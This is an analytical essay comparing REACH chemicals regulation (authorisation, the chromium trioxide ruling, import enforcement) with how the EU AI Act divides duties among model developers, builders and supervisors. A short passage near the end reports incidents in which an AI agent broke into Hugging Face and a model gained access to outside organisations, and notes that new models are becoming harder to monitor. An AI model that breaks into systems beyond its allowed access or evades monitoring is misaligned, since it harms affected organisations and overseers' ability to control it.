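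Suppliers that publish their products under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except suppliers of general-purpose models. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program for reading PDF files does not have to sign anything, but the developer of an open-source language model does. This is stricter than Article 53, which exempts many open-source developers from preparing documentation for builders. The requirement is also hard to apply, because a software firm can download the weights without contacting the developer. Most web services fall outside the exemption too, since a service may be free to use without being open-source.

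The AI Act's protection of trade secrets oddly omits the duty to make written agreements, which is in Article 25(4). Article 25(5), as shown on the AI Act Service Desk's website, protects trade secrets and other confidential information only under paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and does not require anyone to hand over information, so the reference to it may be a mistake. The Act's preamble does state that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, but a preamble only guides how courts read a law.

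Source code and model weights are obvious secrets. Test results are a harder case. A developer may not want competitors to see where its model performs badly, but the builder may need this information to show that its own system is accurate enough. Schnurr suggests that companies publish general information and share test results under a confidentiality agreement.

On Schnurr's reading, a supplier has to answer a request only if it is necessary for a particular duty that the builder has under the Act, and the more an input affects the system's risks, the more the builder may ask about it. The hiring-software firm could ask A for detailed results on how its model ranks older and younger applicants, but could expect much less from the company that supplies the calendar. The agreement should also oblige suppliers to report some things unprompted, since the firm cannot ask about a change to A's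 model that it doesn't know about.

### Direct agreements or link by link

The wording of Article 25(4) suggests that every supplier deals directly with the builder of the high-risk system, which Schnurr calls a bilateral flow. In a sequential flow, each company informs the next one in the chain. Developer B would inform the cloud company, which would inform the agent company, which would inform the hiring-software firm.

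Schnurr prefers the sequential flow, mainly because a company cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. The sequential flow also needs far fewer agreements. If 200 software firms build hiring tools on the same agent, and the agent has ten further suppliers, direct agreements between each firm and all 11 companies would require 200 × 11 = 2,200 contracts. The sequential flow would require only 200 + 10 = 210, assuming the agent company deals directly with all ten suppliers. Each company would deal with suppliers it already knows and pays, and the agent company could switch models without 200 customers having to renegotiate.

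The preamble gives this reading some support because it refers to components that the provider itself has incorporated into the system. Schnurr would go further and limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the builder about the high-risk system. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it. Schnurr argues that duties designed for high-risk systems would otherwise spread to ordinary web services that have nothing to do with hiring.

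Companies have passed information link by link under REACH since 2007, and inspections suggest that much of it can be lost. In the REF-11 inspections of safety data sheets, about a fifth of suppliers had no routine for sending out updates. If each company in a chain passes on four warnings out of five, and the failures are independent, about 51 per cent of warnings remain after three handovers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). About half of Developer B's warnings would therefore reach the hiring-software firm, which is three handovers away. The losses were much greater in the inspections of finished goods.

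A sequential flow under the AI Act would start out weaker than REACH on one point. REACH's Article 33 binds every supplier of an article, however far it is from the final customer. The AI Act's Article 25(4) mentions only the builder and its suppliers, and Schnurr acknowledges that it largely leaves out what those suppliers can demand from companies further up. If Schnurr's limit applied, B would owe the hiring-software firm nothing under Article 25(4), and the agent company would have to bargain for B's test results through the cloud company. The hiring-software firm would still have to meet all its own duties, much as a bicycle importer must know what is in the grips even if the factory will not reply.

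AI companies have some advantages. Most links in the agent's chain are current contracts between companies that exchange data every day, whereas a bicycle importer may buy from a factory that changes its plastics supplier without telling anyone. An automatic notice can also reach a software firm in seconds. This should reduce how much information is lost because someone forgets to pass it on, but it will not help if a supplier has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

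Lost information is also harder to recover for AI agents than for finished goods. Inspectors could measure the foaming agent in a yoga mat in a laboratory, even though no supplier had mentioned it. The hiring-software firm can test how its agent treats invented applicants, but it has no reliable way to find out which models the agent uses, and the web pages the agent reads may change by the next day.

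The sensible course is to keep the link-by-link contracts and also let firms get information directly from model developers. Under REACH, the data sheet for a registered substance carries a registration number, so a reader can look the substance up in ECHA's public database without going through the supplier. A similar rule could require the agent company to give its customers a list of the models in its product, with the developer and version of each. The hiring-software firm could then read B's published documentation itself and subscribe to B's notices of faults and changes, even if the cloud company forgot to forward them. Experience with SCIP suggests keeping such a list short and sending it to the firms that will use it, because SCIP's database of millions of entries helped few of the recyclers it was meant for.

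## Uses that need permission, and who applies for it

Under the duties described so far, a company can sell or use a chemical without anyone's approval. Some of the most dangerous substances are an exception under REACH. After a set date, a company may use one only if the European Commission has authorised the use or an application made in time is still pending. The EU can also restrict a substance by banning a use or setting conditions on it that bind every company. The Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

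### From listing to decision

Authorisation starts with the official list of substances of very high concern. ECHA recommends some of them for a stricter list, Annex XIV, and the Commission decides which to add. For each substance it adds, the Commission sets a "sunset date", after which unauthorised use becomes illegal, and a deadline for applications at least 18 months earlier. A company that applies by the deadline may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, even if that is after the sunset date.

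The applicant submits a chemical safety report and an analysis of possible alternatives. Two ECHA committees then give opinions, one on the risks and the other on the costs, benefits and alternatives. The Commission drafts a decision and needs the support of a qualified majority of member states to adopt it.

If the substance has a safe dose and the applicant keeps exposure below it, the Commission will normally grant the authorisation. Otherwise the applicant must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. Every authorisation has a review period, and a holder that wants to continue must apply again at least 18 months before the period ends.

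In an authorisation case, the company has to prove that it should be allowed to continue the use, whereas in a restriction case ECHA or a national government has to show that the use poses an unacceptable risk. Authorisation therefore comes closer than any other part of REACH to fully reversing the burden of proof.

By June 2025, companies had applied for permission for 585 uses, but nobody had applied for 27 of the 59 substances on the list, according to Doyle's (2025) slides, *Authorisation and Restrictions*. Some companies had presumably switched to alternatives, but the figures do not show whether these were safer. Compounds of hexavalent chromium, the form of the metal that causes lung cancer, accounted for 55 per cent of the uses.

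### Who applies

A manufacturer, an importer or a downstream user can apply for authorisation. Betz-Chrom, a German company, applied for its own use of chromium trioxide, and ECHA's committees recorded its position in the supply chain as "downstream". A manufacturer that applies for its customers' uses makes an upstream application. If it succeeds, the customers do not need their own authorisations, but they must keep to the authorisation's conditions and notify ECHA within three months of the first delivery.

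Upstream applications save a great deal of work, because a plating shop with ten employees could hardly write an analysis of alternatives, nor could ECHA easily read one from every shop. But the supplier then has to describe working conditions in workshops it has never visited. Registrants have the same difficulty with exposure scenarios, but with upstream applications the substance may have no safe dose and the Commission has to approve the result.

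### One application for more than a thousand plating shops

Platers dissolve chromium trioxide in a bath and pass an electric current through it to coat metal parts with hard chromium. The bath can give off a mist that contains hexavalent chromium. The EU added chromium trioxide to Annex XIV in 2013, with a sunset date of 21 September 2017.

In May 2015, seven companies, including the German chemical maker Lanxess, applied together for permission for six broad uses. One was functional chrome plating, which makes parts such as hydraulic rods hard and resistant to wear. Others were decorative plating and surface treatment for aircraft, cars and buildings. The applicants estimated that functional plating alone took place at up to 1,590 sites in the EU.

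ECHA's risk committee concluded that the safety measures in the application were not "appropriate and effective" for most of the uses, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 18.12.2020 partially granting an authorisation for certain uses* (2020). The committee also found too few measurements of what workers breathed in, and too little information to connect those measurements with the conditions at particular sites.

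The socio-economic committee was more favourable. It found that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm, even on worst-case assumptions about health. It knew of no suitable alternative for the uses as a whole, but the uses were so broad that it could not rule out alternatives for some specific products.

The Commission tried to solve this by authorising the main uses only where a customer needed at least one "key functionality" of chromium trioxide, such as hardness or resistance to corrosion. Each customer would have to tell ECHA which one it needed and why. The European Parliament opposed the draft authorisation in a resolution in March 2019, but the Commission adopted its decision in December 2020, leaving decorative plating for later. By then, more than five and a half years had passed since the application, and the plating shops had kept using the substance throughout.

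### What the Court found missing

Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of the authorisation in case C-144/21. The Court found fault with the Commission's reasoning on both risk and alternatives. MRF (2023), a series of case reports, reprints the judgment in Danish.

The applicants based their estimate of workers' exposure in functional plating on measurements from 23 companies, less than 2 per cent of the estimated sites. The Commission replied that nobody could expect data from more than 1,500 workplaces. The Court accepted that upstream applications would be pointless if the applicant had to measure every site. But it held that the burden of proof cannot be lighter for a broader application, because companies would then need less evidence the more uses they asked for.

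A sample of 23 sites can be informative if the sites are alike or were chosen at random. If one site in twenty, or about 80 of the 1,590, had dangerously poor ventilation, even a random sample of 23 would include none of them about 31 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>23</sup>). This sample was not random, and the risk committee had found that sites differed greatly in layout, automation, ventilation and the size of the parts they plated.

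The Commission also argued that the applicants' exposure estimate, 2 micrograms per cubic metre, was only a fifth of the EU's legal workplace limit. The Court pointed out that some measurements were higher and that the risk committee had refused to endorse the figure as safe.

On alternatives, the Court found that the "key functionalities" did not really limit the authorisation, because they seemed to include every useful property of the substance and the Commission had not specified how much of each a product needed. Almost any plated part needs some hardness, so a customer could show that its product had to be hard without showing that only chromium trioxide could make it hard enough.

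In the Commission's view, checking every product would have meant thousands or even millions of assessments. ECHA would then have had time for fewer substances, and companies might have switched to less regulated and less well understood chemicals. This is a serious practical objection, but it counts against authorising such broad uses at least as much as against the Court's standard of evidence.

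The Commission had also required the applicants to gather more exposure data after the decision. The Court held that this could not repair the assessment, because the legal conditions must be met before the Commission grants permission.

The Commission had already lost a similar case, in which Sweden challenged an authorisation for lead chromates, which are pigments used in paint. According to a summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of 25 February 2021, Commission v Sweden* (2021), the judges held that the Commission had failed to verify that no alternatives were available, and that it had been wrong to reject every alternative that involved any loss of performance.

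### Permission without its conditions

The Court kept the authorisation in force for another year so that the safety conditions would not lapse immediately, but the Commission did not replace it before the year ended on 20 April 2024. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *European Court of Justice judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025) explains that the original application was then legally pending again, so the plating shops could continue. But the conditions, the monitoring and the duty to notify ECHA had all lapsed with the authorisation.

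Parliament's victory in court thus left workers with less protection under REACH than the unlawful decision had given them, though ordinary workplace law still applied. The fault lies mainly in combining a rule that lets companies continue while an application is undecided with a procedure that takes years.

The Commission has since told applicants that they need not assess each product separately, but must group products by required performance, precisely enough for an inspector to tell which group a product belongs to. Phrases such as "for demanding sectors" are too vague. An applicant with no measurements from a site must show that conditions there are similar enough to those at sites for which it has measurements.

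Two campaign groups wrote to the Commission that the annulled authorisation was "the tip of the iceberg" (ClientEarth, *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*). The Commission's own review gives them some support, since it found that 12 other pending applications had incomplete analyses of alternatives.

Individual applications have not solved the problem either. Chromium applications overwhelmed ECHA's committees and delayed decisions, according to *European Commission (EC) Advanced Restriction of Chromium(VI) Substances under REACH Regulation*, a summary by the consultancy Freyr Solutions. By June 2025, companies had applied for 585 uses across all substances. If each of the 1,590 plating sites had applied for its own use, plating alone would have accounted for almost three times that number.

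In September 2023, the European Commission therefore asked ECHA to prepare a restriction that would replace authorisation, writing that the existing approach was "no longer appropriate" for controlling the risk from these substances. ECHA later widened the proposal to 13 chromium compounds after finding that companies might otherwise switch from one to another. ECHA's socio-economic committee agreed a draft opinion, and a consultation on it ran until August 2026, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026).

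Industry supports the change but disagrees about how strict it should be. Eurospace (2026), the trade association for Europe's space companies, wants a more predictable system than authorisation but calls the tightest proposed limits disproportionate. Its members use chromium trioxide to protect aluminium parts of rockets and satellites, and they could lose suppliers under strict limits. Eurospace expected the committee's final opinion in November 2026, after which the Commission and the member states have to decide.

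With an exposure limit that applies to everyone, nobody has to predict conditions in 1,590 workshops, because each shop measures its own air and compares the result with the limit. But the restriction will work only if the shops take the measurements and inspectors check them.

### Whether users kept to their conditions

In 2021, before the Court's judgment, inspectors checked whether companies were complying with their authorisation obligations. ECHA's *REF-9 project report on enforcement of compliance with REACH authorisation obligations* (2023) covers 502 inspections, each concerning one substance, at 404 companies in 28 countries. Inspectors found at least one breach in 40 per cent of the inspections, which ECHA describes as higher than usual for EU chemicals law.

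Firms used or sold a substance without any legal basis in only 3 per cent of cases. Far more often, a customer had permission through its supplier but broke the conditions (26 per cent) or failed to notify ECHA as required (20 per cent).

ECHA concludes that companies with their own authorisation complied somewhat better than customers relying on a supplier's. The detailed results are less clear:

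| Share that complied with | Authorisation holders (38 checks) | Customers (324 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions and safety measures | 80–90% | 80% |
| Masks, gloves and other protective equipment | 80–90% | 83% |
| Additional conditions in the decision | About 70% | 83% |
| Monitoring | 80–90% | 70% |

The customers did better on additional conditions, and 38 checks are too few for firm conclusions about the holders. The difference in monitoring is easier to explain, because a holder has discussed its monitoring plan with ECHA during the application, while a customer may first read about it in a data sheet, if it is included at all.

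In 35 per cent of inspections of authorised substances, the company received information about the permitted use or its conditions only after an inspector had intervened. ECHA wrote that this failure puts the whole idea of covering customers through a supplier's authorisation "in question".

The results are not representative of the whole market. Several authorisations for chromium trioxide had also taken effect only a few months before the inspections, so some customers were still learning the rules. However, the conditions applied to substances that cause cancer, and the law required suppliers to update their data sheets without delay.

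### What the AI Act bans and what it allows

Like a REACH restriction, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices covers everyone and involves no application for permission. The list includes social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, systems that infer people's emotions at work. A hiring tool that judged candidates' feelings from their faces in a video interview would be illegal, whoever built the model.

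The Act does not require a permit for a general-purpose model. Even a provider that has to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can release it without waiting for an answer. The hiring-software firm does not need a permit either. It carries out the conformity assessment of its ranking tool without an outside body and can then put the tool on the market.

The AI Act's closest equivalent to REACH authorisation is the approval police need to use live facial recognition in public places. Where national law allows this, a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases, when police must request approval within 24 hours. The police apply, not the company that made the system, because only the police can explain whom they are looking for and why.

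An upstream application for an AI model would raise the same problem as the chromium trioxide application. Suppose a model provider sought permission for "assessing people at work" on behalf of 200 software firms and submitted test results from three of them. By the Court's reasoning, the provider would have to show that the other 197 products were similar enough for those results to apply. A tool that ranks shop assistants by their CVs is probably not similar enough to one that selects engineers for promotion.

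### Permission from a supplier or from an authority

Some model providers have begun to decide for themselves who may use their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own systems. This goes further than ordinary contracts that ban particular uses, because customers could not get the model at all unless Anthropic had chosen them.

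The programme had few customers and one main purpose, so it was more like an authorisation for one company than the application for 1,590 plating sites. In February 2026, the European Commission (2026) gave a single-company authorisation to Doureca, a Portuguese maker of plastic parts, which may use chromium trioxide until July 2030 for two specific steps in plating car parts. In both the programme and the Doureca case, whoever gave permission could ask one identifiable user what it intended to do.

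| | Authorisation by the Commission | Access granted by a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Set by law | Set by the provider |
| Knowledge of the use | From the application and later reports | From the customer, and from its requests if the provider hosts the model |
| Reasons | Published | Published only if the provider wishes |
| Changing or ending permission | Formal review | As the contract allows, often at once |
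| Challenge | EU courts | No special right of appeal |

The provider's main advantages are that it knows the model from testing it and can decide quickly. An authority that took five and a half years to decide would be useless for AI models, which developers usually replace within months.

But a provider also has a commercial interest in the decision, so it may favour large customers or turn away a competitor, and outsiders cannot easily check its reasons. The research group Epoch AI tried to in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). From public evidence, it found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them. A regulator could have asked to see the unpublished tests.

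Accountability differs most when the decision is wrong. Parliament and Sweden could take the Commission to court over permissions given to other parties, without being customers or competitors. ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021) shows how much this mattered, since the Swedish government, not a paint company, got the lead chromate authorisation revoked. If a model provider gives access to a careless customer, the people that customer might harm have no comparable way to challenge the decision beforehand.

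A refusal can also affect third parties. A hospital may depend on software from a small firm that did not get access to Mythos Preview and so could not use it to look for weaknesses. Competition law might help such a firm in some cases, but probably not before an attacker found the weaknesses. A right to know the reasons for the refusal and to get an outside review would help more, provided the reviewer could decide within days.

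## Who enforces the duties, and the problem of imports

ECHA can demand missing studies from a registrant, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. National authorities inspect companies and impose penalties, and each country decides how much of this to do. In a 2024 campaign on imports, Luxembourg reported 161 controls and Italy 75, according to ECHA's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025).

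Like REACH, the AI Act divides supervision between an EU body and national authorities, but it gives the EU body more power than REACH does. The AI Office can investigate model providers itself, and the Commission can fine them. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems and the organisations that use them.

### Who supervises the hiring tool

The Digital Omnibus moved part of this boundary in July 2026. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises the provider of an AI system if the same company, or another in its group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises the providers of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

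| Company | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Developer, for its model | AI Office |
| Developer, for a hiring tool it builds on its own model | AI Office |
| Independent software firm, for a hiring tool built on that model | National authority |
| Employer that uses either tool | National authority |

Two competing hiring tools that run on the same model may therefore have different supervisors.

National authorities keep four groups of systems even if one company developed both the model and the system:

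- systems related to products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

Some sectors already have specialised supervisors, according to the preamble reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

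### When a fault crosses the boundary

Suppose a Spanish employer uses a hiring tool that a model developer built on its own model, and rejected applicants complain of age bias. The Spanish authority can check whether the employer followed the instructions and had a recruiter review the rankings. If it suspects that the tool itself breaks the law, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the matter. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the employer may have filled the job by then.

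Incident reports also reach national authorities indirectly. The developer reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its representative is based. If that country is Ireland, this rule does not require the AI Office to inform the authority in Spain, where the applicants live.

If an independent software firm built the tool, a national authority can order the firm to correct it, but has no power over the model's developer. Under Article 75(3), an authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. But the AI Office can act against the developer only under the rules for models, and for most models those rules do not require tests for age bias. The same model could therefore keep ranking older applicants lower in other firms' tools even if both authorities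 did their jobs properly.

Chemicals inspectors also lose track of faults that started with a supplier elsewhere. In the inspections of finished goods, they seldom referred such cases to the authority responsible for the supplier. REACH does help in one way, because a substance's dossier covers its hazards wherever customers use it. If a Spanish inspector finds that a solvent is more toxic than its data sheet states, ECHA can examine the dossier, and a correction to it should reach customers in every country.

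### How REACH reaches foreign manufacturers

REACH places its duties on companies in the EU. A German company that imports solvent from a manufacturer in India must therefore register the solvent, unless the manufacturer has appointed an "only representative" in the EU to do so. If it has, inspectors may ask the German company to prove that the representative's registration covers the quantity it buys.

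Mixtures are harder to import legally, because REACH requires each substance in them to be registered. If a company imports 10 tonnes of lacquer a year and 20 per cent of it is solvent, the company must make sure that somebody has registered the two tonnes of solvent. But the foreign lacquer maker may regard its recipe as a trade secret. An only representative can solve this problem too, because the maker can share the recipe with its representative without revealing it to customers.

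### What inspectors found in imports

The 2024 campaign, called REF-12, tested how well this works. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 controls.

| What they checked | Number | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, all substances that needed it | 803 | 18% |
| Substances imported on their own | Part of the 803 | 7% |
| Substances imported in mixtures | Part of the 803 | 32% |
| Products that might contain restricted substances | 1,329 | 16% |
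| Jewellery | 780 of the 1,329 | 18% |
| Substances that need authorisation | 21 | 4 cases |

The 16 per cent is a share of products, 214 out of 1,329 by ECHA's count. The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a paper for environment ministers, mistakenly calls it a share of the restricted substances checked. A fifth of the jewellery checked for nickel exceeded the limit. Inspectors also found seven breaches of the asbestos ban in 28 checks on parts of radio-controlled model cars, almost twenty years after the ban took full effect.

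Importers had registered 37 per cent of substances imported on their own, and non-EU companies' only representatives had registered 56 per cent. For substances in mixtures, the shares were 38 and 30 per cent. Almost all of the difference in registration between the two groups therefore comes from the representatives. This fits one of ECHA's explanations, that companies outside the EU do not know the rules. ECHA also suggests that some EU importers lack the knowledge or the will to comply.

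Brexit probably explains some of the failures. Registrations held by British companies became invalid when the United Kingdom left, unless the companies transferred them to the EU or registered again. Of the 89 substances from the UK that needed registration, 28 per cent were not registered, compared with 16 per cent of the 299 from China.

None of these percentages describes imports as a whole, because inspectors concentrated on goods where they expected to find breaches, as ECHA explained on its podcast. In an earlier campaign, REF-7, inspectors found registrations missing for only 6.5 per cent of substances, but that campaign also covered manufacturers in the EU, so the two results do not show that imports got worse. But in the REF-10 campaign on consumer products, according to ChemistryViews, inspectors found more breaches among products from outside the European Economic Area, or of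 unknown origin, than among the rest.

Border checks worked well when inspectors made them. Customs refused entry to 88 per cent of the faulty goods that inspectors caught before release, and let in another 8 per cent after the importer had corrected the fault. But in 80 per cent of the registration checks, chemicals inspectors worked from import data that customs had sent them on request. This method does not hold up the goods, so an unregistered solvent could already be in a paint maker's tanks by the time an inspector visited.

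The two kinds of officials also need to work together. Customs officers working alone found no missing registrations in 23 checks, while joint teams found them in 14 per cent of 63 checks. The number of checks is small, but customs officers are unlikely to spot an unregistered ingredient without a chemist's help.

### Parcels from online shops

A wholesaler that imports 10,000 necklaces in a container has an EU address, and one laboratory test may be enough to stop the whole consignment. If a foreign web shop posts the same necklaces to 10,000 customers, inspectors face 10,000 parcels and perhaps no EU company to hold responsible. The customers have no duties under REACH and no way to measure nickel.

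The Council's paper warns that the growth in such parcels makes it harder to inspect often and thoroughly enough. Testing is also expensive. Inspectors can check a tray of rings for lead in minutes with a hand-held scanner, but phthalates in plastic toys need slower laboratory work. ECHA found that this is partly why authorities concentrated on jewellery.

### Models from outside the EU

The AI Act places its duties directly on the foreign developer. Article 54 requires a model provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting the model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions, but the developer remains the provider. Under REACH, by contrast, an "only representative" takes over the duty to register.

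Developers of open-source models do not need a representative in the EU unless the model poses a systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore have nobody there to contact about a model that thousands of European companies have downloaded.

Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer can count as a model's provider even if it never offered the model in the EU. This is normally the case when it supplies the model to a builder outside the EU, and the builder then sells a product based on it in the EU. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, including the use of its model in products meant for the EU, the builder becomes the provider. Tencent, for example, has released some of its Hunyuan models under licences that do not apply in the EU.

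Now suppose the hiring-software firm has eight employees in Portugal and wants to build its tool on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its position depends on the licence and on the size of the model:

| The Chinese developer's choice | Provider of the model | Consequence for the Portuguese firm |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Developer | No right to documentation under Article 53, and perhaps no contact in the EU |
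| Open-source licence, systemic risk | Developer | A right to documentation, and a representative whom the AI Office can question |
| Licence that excludes the EU | Portuguese firm | A model provider's duties, for a model it did not train |

In the last case, the firm would have to summarise training data it has never seen. The open-source exemption would probably not help, because a licence that bans use in the EU is not open in the sense the guidelines require. If the model posed a systemic risk, the firm would also have to test it for dangerous capabilities and protect its weights from theft, even though the developer had already published them. The firm would also be breaking the licence. The only sensible choice is to use a different model, but the firm would have to read the licence to know this.

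The rule has a reasonable purpose. Without it, a developer could say its model was not for the EU market while the model reached the EU through other companies' products, and nobody would be responsible for it. The rule resembles the one for importers under REACH, but the Portuguese firm cannot buy a share in existing test data as an importer can. The developer also has no reason to help a customer it has told not to use its model.

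Enforcement is also likely to be weaker than for chemicals. Downloads do not pass through customs, so the AI Office would have to find out which model the tool contains from the firm's own documents or from a complaint. If a developer has no offices, staff or sales in the EU, a fine may be impossible to collect. The Commission can order a model off the market, but copies on European computers would keep working. The Portuguese firm, the smallest company in the chain, is the easiest to punish because the authorities can still act against it.

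### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests, and that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office,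 so it sees the office's letters directly, but it also earns money from companies that worry about them.

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes two lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced models and the other into copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training data. The article's author, who advises companies that use other firms' models, found that clients tended to see the letters as OpenAI's problem.

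The safety questions followed incidents in the summer in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) notes that Regnier also mentioned a recall, the Act's strongest measure, which the Commission had not previously raised in public over particular incidents.

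The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about these break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. If it does not, the Commission has chosen a difficult first case, although the companies' answers could still be useful.

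By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, but the early signs are better than a sceptic might have expected. The AI Office wrote to dozens of companies within weeks of getting its powers and rejected answers it thought inadequate. But by writing to companies, it mostly learns what they choose to tell it. Uuk also summarises an open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about training compute and test results independently.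 ECHA's experience supports their case, because many of the faults in registration dossiers were found only when somebody checked.

Verification needs staff, and the Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources. This requirement is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on each year's budget. For AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also recover the cost of its work on a breach from the company responsible. That may help it pay for long investigations, but it cannot recover the cost of checks that find no breach.

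### National authorities and guidelines that are running late

National authorities have been slower to start. Member states should have designated them by August 2025, and the preamble to the Digital Omnibus lists delays in doing so as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but does not give the number of countries that were late. On 18 November 2026, member states compared experiences of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate their work on the Act, so some authorities are evidently active. The delay matters less than it seems for the hiring example, because the rules for the software firm and the employer do not apply until December 2027.

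Guidance has also been delayed. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on which systems are high-risk and published a draft on 19 May. A template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must carry out is still a draft, and the Commission is accepting comments on it until 15 January 2027.

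The guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain matter most for dividing duties. They were promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* but were still unpublished in July 2026. Until they appear, the Portuguese firm must negotiate with its suppliers without official guidance on how much it may ask for. The duty does not apply for another year, but suppliers are writing their standard contracts now, and a small customer will find those hard to change later.

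### The revision of REACH that the Commission dropped

In October 2020 the Commission announced a revision of REACH that was meant to close several of the gaps. It was to improve registration dossiers, simplify authorisation and restriction, and tighten control of imports. The Commission then postponed the proposal several times. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version.

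On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the Commissioner for the environment, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal to revise REACH. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), written by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, attributes the decision to a need for legal certainty and predictability. The lawyers also see it as a response to political pressure, notably from Germany. The Council's paper adds that chemical companies face high energy costs and foreign competition, and want stable rules before they invest.

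The Commission will instead amend the technical annexes of REACH, which does not require a new law. This could still have large effects, for instance by requiring more data on substances made in small quantities. But the lawyers think the Commission is no longer considering a duty to register polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, or changes to the registration and authorisation procedures. The problems that the chromium trioxide case exposed in authorisation would then remain in the law, and the EU would have to keep using restrictions to work around them.

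The Council presidency's reply was awkward for the Commission. In its paper for the ministers' meeting of 25 June, the presidency accepted that a full revision might no longer be possible soon, but it cited the REF-12 results and noted that the revision had treated imports as a central issue. It asked ministers which measures, legislative or not, could close the gap.

The Commission's economic argument is also weaker for imports than for the rest of the revision. The paper lists non-EU competitors that do not comply with EU rules among the pressures on European chemical companies. Stable rules do little to help a German paint maker if nobody enforces them against a rival that imports lacquer with unregistered ingredients, because the German company pays, directly or through its suppliers, to register its ingredients and the rival does not.

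The Commission has promised stronger enforcement against such imports, and reforms of EU customs and market surveillance law may supply some of the missing powers. Using existing powers better would also help. ECHA recommends more checks before customs releases goods, and more detailed customs codes for mixtures so that officials can tell which consignments a chemist should examine.

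## Rival ways to divide the duties, and liability when harm occurs

An authority can enforce a duty only against the company that owes it. REACH makes registrants responsible for hazard data and generally makes customers responsible for uses their suppliers have not assessed. Writers on AI disagree about which companies should owe which duties, and laws outside the EU divide those duties in several ways.

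### Most duties on model providers

One argument for making model providers responsible is that a regulator can watch a few dozen providers more easily than thousands of software firms. Providers also know how they trained their models, and a provider that corrects a fault in a hosted model corrects it for every customer at once. Otherwise, if 200 firms' hiring tools run on a model that marks down older applicants, each firm would have to find the fault and work around it.

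During the AI Act negotiations, a group of European civil society organisations argued in an open letter, which Brown quotes, that moving the duties entirely to downstream companies "would make these systems less safe", because those companies lack the skills and access to change the model. Teichmann gives the example of a model that sometimes reproduces personal data from its training text. Its developer can reduce the problem through further training or filters, but a company that only uses the model has little chance of doing so.

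Even the letter's signatories wanted some duties to fall on companies further down the chain, which they thought were better placed to arrange human oversight and to test accuracy for a particular use.

The best reply is that a model has too many uses for its developer to make all of them safe. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) criticised a proposal by EU governments to impose risk-management and accuracy requirements on general-purpose models. The same language model might search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and good design cannot guarantee that it will be fair in each use. Such rules would also cover models used only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

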